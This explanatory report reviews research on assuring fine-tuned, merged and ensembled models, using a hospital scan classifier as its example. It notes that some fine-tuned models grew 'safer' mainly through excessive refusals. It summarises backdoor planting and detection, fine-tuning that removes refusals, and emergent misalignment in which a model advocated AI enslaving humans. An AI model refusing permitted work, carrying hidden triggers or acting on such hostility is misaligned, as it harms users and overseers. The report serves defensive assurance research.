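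A Microsoft scanner lets a language model write freely and searches the output for memorised fragments of poisoned training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls it a significant advance, but notes that it focuses on fixed triggers and offers no formal guarantee. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter and found that only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor.

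Misbehaviour might also be caught when it happens. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers using a model's internal activity detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, without information about the trigger. The classifiers scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who trained a backdoor against such a classifier might still get past it.

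There are also mathematical limits to detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any input slightly and obtain the answer it wants. The paper has two main results, which rest on different assumptions:

- If the client can only send inputs and read outputs, the company can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier. No efficient test can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe.
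- If the client can also inspect the weights and the training data, the result covers only certain simple models that rely on random features, such as a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The company tampers with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

These theorems rule out a general test that could certify a model as free of backdoors from its answers alone. A hospital that uses a model through a provider's interface therefore has to trust the people and process behind it, however many queries the hospital runs. The theorems do not show that backdoors in today's large networks are undetectable to someone who has the weights, or that actual attackers use such methods.

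The theorems concern detection, so they do not rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that one specialised training method made removal more successful without requiring knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem. Their programme found ways to reduce the danger, but none that let a defender be certain the model was clean.

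### How fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that a buyer may assume are still in place. Developers usually train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of this protection from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened it, though to a lesser extent.

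Recent tests of newer models show the same tendency. Behrouzi and colleagues compared their ten base models with ten public models that other developers had derived from them. The average attack success rate rose from 44.5% for the base models to 53.8% for the derived models, but individual results varied widely.

| Base model | Adapted for | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
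| Phi-4-mini | Chinese-language reasoning and science | 25.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultation | 54.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% |

Nine of the ten models became easier to attack, and only the Russian model improved. The base models' figures matter just as much, because a model that fails on a quarter or two-thirds of hostile prompts provides little assurance for an adapted model to inherit.

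Because other people made these adapted models with different data and methods, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one step. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) did the fine-tuning themselves, training five models on four routine tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and judging whether a film review is positive, with 9,000 examples for each. The average attack success rate rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. In the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuning on news sorting raised it from 41.0% to 60.0%. In Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions lowered it slightly, from 36.7% to 34.1%. The two studies used different prompts and automatic judges, so it makes sense to compare the increases, 9.3 and 7.7 points, but not the rates themselves.

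The type of task may matter even more. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *EnchTable* that models fine-tuned for programming gave unsafe answers 80.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for mathematics and 8.3% for medicine.

One explanation is that safety training is shallow. It normally comes late, uses little data compared with pretraining and changes the weights only modestly, so later training on something else can overwrite it. This would explain why training on harmless data can make a model less safe. But it would not help a developer predict which models will become less safe, and the documentation does not seem to help either. Han and Takahashi found that neither the task nor the safety notes on a model card could replace measurement.

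The results also show why one safety score is not enough. The fine-tuned Qwen models were on average about as safe as their base, but they scored 20.1 points worse on unnecessary refusals. One gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on unnecessary refusals, so it had become safer largely by refusing too much. In the Llama family, safety fell by 4.9 points on average, although that group includes the original model before safety training and at least one model deliberately modified to stop refusing.

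The hospital's image classifiers do not refuse requests, but they can still lose other abilities when fine-tuned. If a base model recognises a rare condition that is absent from the hospital's training scans, fine-tuning may weaken that ability without affecting the test score.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments on refusals, fine-tuning weakened protections that earlier training had added. It can also produce new misbehaviour with no obvious connection to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some advocating that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful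 or hostile answers to these questions.

The researchers then changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour did not appear. The model seems to have learned from the deception as well as the faulty code. In another version, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger. A developer who tested any of these models on programming alone would have found the insecure code but none of the hostility. An adapted model therefore needs some tests well outside the task it was adapted for.

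A trait can pass between models through data that appear meaningless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. A tendency towards harmful answers spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

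The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. The researchers proved a theorem that helps explain this: if both models start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the first model's outputs cannot move the second further from the first, whatever the inputs are.

Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, and the two may well come from the same family. The new model can then inherit traits from the first that reading or filtering the examples will not reveal. The developer needs to know which model generated the data and which base model it came from, and should test the new model for the generating model's known faults.

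### Protecting and repairing adapted models

In safety pretraining, developers rewrite or filter unsafe material in the data from which a model first learns. Models made this way keep more of their safety during fine-tuning, but they may be less capable. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to give an ordinary model this more lasting safety without making it less capable. They had the model write responses to safety-related prompts, and used a safety-pretrained model to correct its predictions word by word. When they later fine-tuned the corrected model, the success rate of attacks on it rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a model with conventional safety training. On tests of general ability it scored 48.2%, against 27.4% for the safety-pretrained model. Both models have only 1.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning still made the corrected model less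 safe, so a developer would have to measure the loss.

Wang and colleagues instead repair models after fine-tuning. They extract a reusable set of weights by comparing a safe model with a deliberately weakened copy, and add it to other models of the same family. For each new model, they adjust only the strength of these weights, using a few examples. This reduced the average attack success rate from 39.9% to 28.4%, below the 32.2% measured before fine-tuning, and left accuracy on the routine tasks at about 90%. The method requires compatible architectures, and the researchers tested it only on single text messages. They warn that automatic judges can misclassify answers.

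Han and Takahashi's patch needs no further training, but it repairs less. It recovered about 55% of the overall loss in the Llama family and about 36% in the Qwen family, where safety traded off more sharply against general ability and willingness to answer.

Behrouzi and colleagues report the most complete repair. They identify the neurons in the base model that respond most strongly to harmful requests, and retrain only the matching neurons in each adapted model. The average attack success rate fell from 53.8% to 0.8%, and no model remained above 1.6%. These figures apply to attackers who can only send prompts. Someone who has the weights could retrain the model again, and Behrouzi and colleagues do not claim that their method prevents this.

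A safety repair that works on one model can make another less safe. *EnchTable* describes an earlier method that adds a fixed "safety vector" to a model's weights. It reduced the rate of unsafe answers to 2.0% in the programming models but raised it from 8.3% to 23.3% in the medical models. A hospital that chose this repair based only on the programming results would have almost tripled its model's rate of unsafe answers.

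Every repair changes the model, so it invalidates earlier test results, just as fine-tuning invalidates the seller's test results. It makes sense to fine-tune, repair and compress the model before running the final tests.

### Which evidence the developer can reuse

The inheritance argument fails as a general rule, but some evidence about a base model still applies after adaptation. Whether it applies depends on whether it describes the base model's past, a part that has stayed the same, or the behaviour of the whole network.

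| Evidence about the base model | Use for the adapted model |
|---|---|
| Origin, licence and training records | Reusable as facts about the base model. The developer adds records of its own data, settings and repairs. |
| Known faults and successful attacks | Reusable as a list of things to test for. A fault may have disappeared, but the developer has to check. |
| Measurements of frozen layers | Reusable if the weights are identical and the developer prepares the inputs in the same way. They do not cover the new layers. |
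| Accuracy and error rates | The developer must measure these again on cases from the new use. |
| Refusals and other safety behaviour | The developer must test these again, including outside the new task and for excessive refusals. |
| Scans for backdoors | The developer must repeat these after each fine-tuning. A clean result is weak evidence, especially for unfamiliar types of backdoor. |

Evidence of a base model's weaknesses is therefore more reusable than evidence of its safety. An attack that worked on the base model gives the hospital a specific reason to try it on the adapted one, but the hospital still has to try attacks that failed, because fine-tuning may have removed the protection. Ashmore and colleagues allow evidence to be reused only if its assumptions also hold in the new domain. That condition is hard to meet for the behaviour of a whole network, since one of the assumptions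 was that the weights would stay the same.

The seller can still save the hospital a lot of work by supplying the tests along with the scores. The hospital could then run the same tests on the base model and the adapted one, and have its radiologists concentrate on the cases where the answers differ.

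## How models are combined and what independence would be worth

The hospital's second inference was that three good models together are safer than one. How much safer depends on the rule for combining their answers and on how often the models miss the same scans. The simplest calculations assume that the models fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another.

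### Rules for combining answers

Each of the hospital's models misses 5% of dangerous scans. Suppose each also raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. Under a majority vote, the system misses a dangerous scan if at least two of the three models do. If the models fail independently, the chance of exactly two misses is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, because any of the three could be the one that catches it. The chance of three misses is 0.05³. The total is 0.725%, about a seventh of a single model's miss rate.

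The system could instead raise an alarm whenever any model does. It would then miss a dangerous scan only if all three models missed it, which would happen once in 8,000 dangerous scans. But it would raise a false alarm whenever at least one model did, which would happen on 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of harmless scans.

| Rule, if the models fail independently | Dangerous scans missed | False alarms on harmless scans |
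|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 5% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Alarm if any model alarms | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Alarm only if all three alarm | 14.3% | 0.0125% |

A majority vote treats false alarms and missed hazards alike, so it is a poor fit for systems where one is much worse than the other. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four of them recognise an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, the fifth mistakes it for a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The majority is right in this example, but if the fifth module were right, the same rule would make the car hit someone.

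deVadoss and Artzt's proposal borrows from methods that keep a network of computers working when some of them send false or contradictory messages. Such a network needs 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones, so four modules can tolerate one fault. This guarantees that the working modules agree on an answer, as long as no more than f are faulty. But it doesn't limit how many modules misread the same difficult image, so deVadoss and Artzt also recommend modules with different designs and training data.

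A system can also refuse to answer when its models disagree, but this gives no protection when they all make the same mistake. With independent failures, the hospital's three models would disagree on 14.25% of scans and all be wrong together on 0.0125%. If the hospital sends every disputed scan to a radiologist, refusing has almost the same effect as the "any alarm" rule. In a car there may be no time to ask a person, so the designers need a safe automatic response, such as slowing down.

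These rules use only each model's yes or no, whereas averaging uses the models' scores. Suppose the cut-off for an alarm is 0.5 and three models score a scan at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9. A majority vote raises no alarm, but averaging does, because the average is 0.6. If the scores are 0.1, 0.55 and 0.55, the vote raises an alarm but averaging does not, because the average is 0.4. Averaging therefore lets one confident model outweigh two less confident ones, which is useful only if confident models are usually right. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. The effect of averaging on misses and false alarms also depends on the cut-off, so the hospital has to choose a new one for the averaged score rather than reuse a single model's.

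### Why good models miss the same scans

Suppose that 90% of the dangerous scans are easy, and each model misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the bleed is small or the patient moved, and each model misses 41% of those. Each model still misses 5% overall, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. Assume too that the models still fail independently among scans of the same type.

The majority vote now misses 0.03% of the easy scans and 36.6% of the hard ones, or 3.7% overall. This is five times the rate for independent failures and not much better than a single model's 5%. The "any alarm" rule misses 0.69%, which is still better than the vote but 55 times its rate for independent failures. If the hospital tested each model separately, it could not tell the two situations apart, because each model misses 5% of scans in both.

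The difference can change which rule the hospital should choose. In 2,000 scans, of which 100 are dangerous, the "any alarm" rule produces about 257 more false alarms than the vote if false alarms are independent. If misses were also independent, it would prevent only 0.7 more misses than the vote, so it would be worthwhile only if a miss did at least as much harm as about 360 false alarms. With easy and hard scans, it prevents three more misses than the vote, and the break-even point falls to about 86 false alarms. A hospital that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm would therefore wrongly choose the vote if it assumed that misses were independent.

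Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the general result for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They imagine the whole population of programs that such teams might produce. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of those programs that fail on it. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a given x is θ(x)². For an input drawn at random from those that occur in use, the chance that both fail is therefore the mean of θ². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

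P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the scan example, the mean miss rate is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. The variance is 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.05)² + 0.1 × (0.41 − 0.05)² = 0.0144. Two models therefore both miss 1.69% of dangerous scans (0.0025 + 0.0144 = 0.0169), compared with 0.25% if they failed independently. When one model misses a scan, the other misses it 34% of the time instead of 5%, because the first miss makes it 82% likely that the scan is a hard one.

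A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult. We can therefore expect programs from separate teams to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never speak to each other. Eckhardt and Lee show the same effect with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, under another 60%, and both conditions are equally common. Neither coin influences the other, and each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected under independence.

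That gap is small because the coins' chances vary little. When failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs, the gap can be very large. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.0034% of inputs. The actual figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

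Adding more models may not solve the problem. In one hypothetical case with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that it would take 17 programs for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs, compared with five if the programs failed independently. Larger groups can also do worse than smaller ones, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely on any input that more than half of the population of programs gets wrong.

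For example, suppose that only 5% of dangerous scans are hard, and that each model misses 60% of those and about 2.1% of the rest. A single model again misses 5% of dangerous scans, while a vote among three models misses 3.4%. As the number of models grows, the vote gets nearly all the easy scans right and nearly all the hard ones wrong, so its miss rate rises back towards 5%.

The Eckhardt-Lee result describes the average pair from a population, and a particular pair can do better or worse. It applies to trained models if the population is the set of models that a given training method might produce. The hospital fine-tuned all three of its models on the same scans, so a mistake in the labels could make some inputs difficult for all of them and increase the variance. The formula does not give the size of that variance, and the hospital can find out how often its models fail together only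 by testing them all on a common set of scans.

### Making models fail on different inputs

The result is less discouraging if the developer builds the models in different ways, because different methods may find different inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this case. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

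P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. When A and B are the same method, the covariance equals the variance, and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose method A produces models that miss 41% of scans with small bleeds, while method B produces models that miss 41% of blurred scans. Each problem affects 10% of the dangerous scans, with no overlap, and each method's models miss 1% of the other dangerous scans. Models from either method still miss 5% overall. But a model from A and a model from B will both miss the same dangerous scan in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent and 1.69% for two models from the same method. The covariance between the A and B models'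 misses is 0.0009 − 0.0025 = −0.0016.

A developer cannot assume such a favourable result. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify claiming negative covariance in a real application, because nobody knows the difficulty functions. They expected the covariance to be positive in practice, though smaller than the variance for two programs built by a single method of the same quality. Using different methods should therefore help, but the developer has to measure how much.

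How well a combination works also depends on how reliable each model is and how their outputs are combined, not just on how much the models differ. If method B makes much less reliable models than method A, a mixed pair can fail more often than two models from A. With a majority vote, different models can do worse than identical ones. Suppose that models 1 and 2 miss one group of scans, models 2 and 3 miss a second group, and models 1 and 3 miss a third. If each group makes up 2.5% of the dangerous scans, each model misses 5%, but the vote misses all three groups, or 7.5%. Three copies of the same model would miss 5%. The "any alarm" rule would catch all of these scans, because one model recognises each group.

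The combination rule and the choice of models therefore have to suit each other. Littlewood and Miller proved that when one correct component is enough, spreading the components as evenly as possible over the available methods is best, all else being equal. For example, five models are better split over three methods as two, two and one than as three, one and one.

Deliberately developing different versions of software also has drawbacks that the mathematics does not cover. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used differently developed software in the flight controls of several aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements.

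For trained models, the developer can vary the base model, the architecture or the data. Two common training methods vary the data automatically. One of them, bagging (short for bootstrap aggregation), trains each model on its own random sample of the training examples. The developer draws each sample with replacement and makes it as large as the original collection, so it contains about 63% of the different examples, some of them several times. Combining the models reduces misses and false alarms caused by the peculiarities of one sample. But if the original collection contains no scans of a rare condition, the samples won't contain any either, so bagging cannot help with that condition.

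Boosting trains models one after another, giving more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong so that the later ones do better on them. This can reduce misses on hard scans, but it can also give more weight to mislabelled examples. If someone has labelled a group of harmless scans as dangerous, boosting may teach the ensemble to raise false alarms on similar ones. Since the later models are specialised, their individual error rates are a poor guide to the ensemble's, so the hospital would have to test the ensemble as a whole.

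### Sending each input to one model

A system can use a router to choose one specialist model for each input instead of having the specialists vote. The system then loses the second opinion that an ensemble provides. Suppose a specialist misses 3% of the scans it was trained for and 40% of others. If the router sends 2% of scans to the wrong specialist, the system misses 0.98 × 3% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 3.7%. The same calculation applies to false alarms. The hospital also has to assure the router itself.

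In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues classified German road signs with a system that combines routing and refusal. A checking network estimates how likely the first model is to read an image correctly. If the estimate is above 0.9, the system uses that model. Otherwise the image goes to a second checker and model, and then, if necessary, to a third pair. If no checker's estimate is high enough, the system refuses to answer and hands over to another safety measure, such as slowing the car.

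| System, tested on 12,630 images | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First model with its checker | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| All three models and checkers | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

The middle row shows that refusal, not the extra models, reduced the wrong answers. The second and third models mainly made the system refuse less often, and they added some wrong answers. When Aldomà and colleagues forced the system to answer every time, its accuracy was 67.3%, only 4.8 points higher than the first model's alone. Refusing also lost some correct answers, since the first model would have read about a quarter of the refused images correctly. These were small networks with low accuracy, so a better model would probably leave fewer errors for a checker to catch.

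### Merging several models into one

Developers can also combine models by merging their weights, which produces a single new network. They first subtract the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model, to find out what fine-tuning changed. They then add these changes to the base, each multiplied by a chosen strength λ:

merged weights = base + λ₁ × (model 1 − base) + λ₂ × (model 2 − base).

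If both strengths are one half, the result is the plain average of the two models. Some methods alter the changes first. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where two models moved a weight in opposite directions. DARE discards a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest. All of these methods need models with matching architectures, and normally a common base. Merging requires no further training. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *When Skills Meet Safety* that public platforms now host tens of thousands of merged models.

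A merged model runs as a single network, so it needs less computation than an ensemble of three models, which runs three networks. But it produces only one answer, so there can be no vote and no disagreement to trigger a refusal. The independence calculations therefore do not apply to merged models.

Averaging models' weights has a different effect from averaging their answers. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if both are −1. Averaging these two versions gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network returns zero for every input. Models fine-tuned from the same base are much less likely to fail this badly when merged, because their weights started out equal. But because merging two correct models can produce a useless one, the developer still has to test the merged model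 as a new model.

Ma and colleagues tested whether language models keep their safety behaviour when developers merge in a new skill. They made 120 merged models from three base models, adding either a mathematics skill or the changes from a model modified to stop refusing. They counted how many of 400 harmful prompts got a harmful answer. Before merging, the rates were 20% for a Qwen model, 17% for a Llama model and 48% for a Mistral model.

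Adding the mathematics skill did not make the Qwen and Llama models measurably less safe. Their rates fell to as little as 9% and 7%, although this was mostly an artefact of how the automatic judges scored prompts about copyright. Adding the non-refusing model's changes raised the rates to as much as 61% and 54%. The Mistral model became less safe with either addition. The choice among the four merging methods made little difference, at most 3.5 points.

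Qwen and Llama models with the mathematics skill looked about equally safe on a fixed list of prompts, but not when Ma and colleagues repeated part of the test with attacks that adjust to the model under test. These attacks succeeded 28% to 38% of the time against the Qwen models, but at most 12% of the time against the corresponding Llama models. The original Qwen model was also vulnerable to such attacks, so the merged models had mostly inherited the weakness.

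Merging can also destroy one safety skill while keeping another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small language model. They trained one to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm, and it sorted 77.0% correctly. They trained the other to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, and it refused 88.0%. They then merged the two copies using four standard methods. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of harmful requests, but at most 12.9% of their harm ratings were correct, compared with about 25% for guessing.

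The changes from the refusal training were four to five times larger in each layer and outweighed the others, although the two sets did not oppose each other. A developer who tested only refusals would have noticed very little wrong. When the researchers gave both copies the same number of training examples, three of the methods still destroyed the ability to rate harm. The fourth preserved slightly more of it, at 20.0%, but the merged model then refused only 29.2% of harmful requests. The experiment used one model with a billion parameters and equal merging strengths, so other combinations may do better.

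Merging can also restore safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports that merging the changes from safety training into Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance made them substantially safer, with little or no loss of specialist knowledge. But *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that when two instruction-tuned models were merged back towards their base models, their safety scores on a test of toxic language fell towards those of the base models. Their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same.

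The same paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model. Its results are consistent with that, but the tiny network shows that a merged model's behavior need not fall between that of its parents. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends adversarial testing of merged models because combining weights may create new vulnerabilities.

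### A complex model with a simple backup

An input that causes one complex model in an ensemble to fail is likely to be hard for the others. Engineers can avoid this problem by pairing a complex component with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analyse this arrangement in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its backup is a much simpler hard-wired system. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

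Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it has to act. Let p_B be the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one such occasion on which it would fail. Then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Littlewood and Rushby's proof starts from the facts that the system fails only if both channels fail and that B can fail only if it is imperfect. They then assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. The system's chance of failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect. They can multiply the probabilities of these two events because B's imperfection does not depend on the input. A's failure may show that an input is hard, but this does not make B more likely to contain a fault.

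The multiplication is valid only if the assessors know p_A and p_B, which in practice they have to estimate. They might raise both estimates for the same reason, for example because they suspect that the engineers misunderstood what the system must do or that both channels rely on the same broken sensor. Littlewood and Rushby give such common causes a separate probability C, and assume that the system certainly fails if one is present. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B, where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for the case without a common cause.

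In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, A fails once in 1,000 demands, and the assessors give B a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. The bound is then about 2 in 100,000. Even if both channels' figures improved to 1 in 10,000, the bound would remain slightly above 1 in 100,000, because C would account for nearly all of it. In both reactors and ensembles, better components cannot lower the bound below the risk from a shared flaw in the requirements.

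Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, give a method that does not assume that assessors' doubts about A and B are independent. Suppose the assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is below the same limit. Multiplying the two limits and adding the two doubts, of 5% and 10%, gives at least 85% confidence that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, to a "quasi-perfect" backup, whose chance of failure is tiny but not zero.

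A second channel also adds its own false alarms, and suppressing them can defeat the channel's purpose. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped in flight because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby describe how a fault in the active fuel-control computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. The designers had probably wanted to avoid false warnings, since the control computers had better data. The investigators recommended that the separate device always be able to trigger the warning.

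A neural network cannot usually serve as the simple channel. The hospital knows that each of its models misses some scans, so the probability that the model is imperfect is 1, and the bound is just p_A. No simple program can recognise every dangerous scan either. The hospital could instead use a timer that moves any scan to the front of the queue if no radiologist has opened it within an hour. The safety requirement would then be that no dangerous scan waits much longer than an hour.

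Suppose one model misses 5% of dangerous scans, the timer has a 1% chance of being faulty, and C is 0.1%, mainly to allow for nights with too few radiologists. The bound is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.15%. Replacing the single model with the three-model vote, which misses 3.7%, lowers the bound only to 0.14%. With these invented figures, the timer helps far more than two extra models. Accurate models are still needed, because an hour's delay may be too long for some conditions.

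This works because a program can measure waiting time without understanding the scan. Many safety requirements can't be checked so simply. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. A simple monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. But a car may need to stop for a pedestrian and only slow down slightly for another moving vehicle, and a laser signal alone can't distinguish them. A monitor that stops the car for every object makes the car hard to use, while one that has to recognise pedestrians in camera images needs a complex model of its own, which nobody can plausibly claim is faultless.

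## How often different models fail together

Eckhardt and Lee's result gives a reason to expect joint failures, but it does not predict how often they occur. Researchers have measured this rate for separately written programs and, more recently, for language models and image models.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of a missile-defence system. Each program had to examine radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and tested their own programs, which then had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several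 million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs.

The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those inputs. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

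Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. But a shared mistake did not always produce many joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results at limited precision, but this mistake made two or more programs fail together on only eight inputs.

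This approach, in which separately written programs vote, is called N-version programming. One of its main advocates, Algirdas Avizienis, and three of his former students objected that the programs were too small and too casually developed, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, which had found hardly any identical faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The experiment the critics cited had counted identical faults rather than inputs on which programs failed together, so it could not test independence. Different faults can also make programs fail together, and many of the faults that did so in the 27 programs had seemed unrelated. *An experimental evaluation of software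 redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which used a development process close to the one the critics favoured. According to Knight and Leveson, that experiment reached the same conclusion about independence as theirs, and one of the critics was on its team.

The reply is convincing about independence, but Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. In their experiment, groups of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about 17 times less often than single programs. In NASA's experiment, voting reduced the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. If the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on only about 0.0001% of inputs, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 35.

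For decades, the cost of writing several versions of a program discouraged most developers from trying N-version programming. Language models can now write programs cheaply, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes new experiments. Versions written by language models may also share mistakes if the models tend to go wrong in the same way.

### Language models and shared wrong answers

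Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of more than 350 language models, most of them from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

The Helm leaderboard covered 71 models, on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random picking.

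Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and unrelated models may choose them. For an ensemble, the reason for the agreement hardly matters, since a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of its members make. But the hospital needs to know how often two models get the same question wrong, which these percentages do not show. Its models answer only yes or no, so two models that miss the same scan always give the same wrong answer.

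More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. On Helm, the expected agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only about 2 points higher for two models from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company nearly 7, and a shared base architecture nearly 8. Accuracy may have this effect because good models fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the official answer.

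Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

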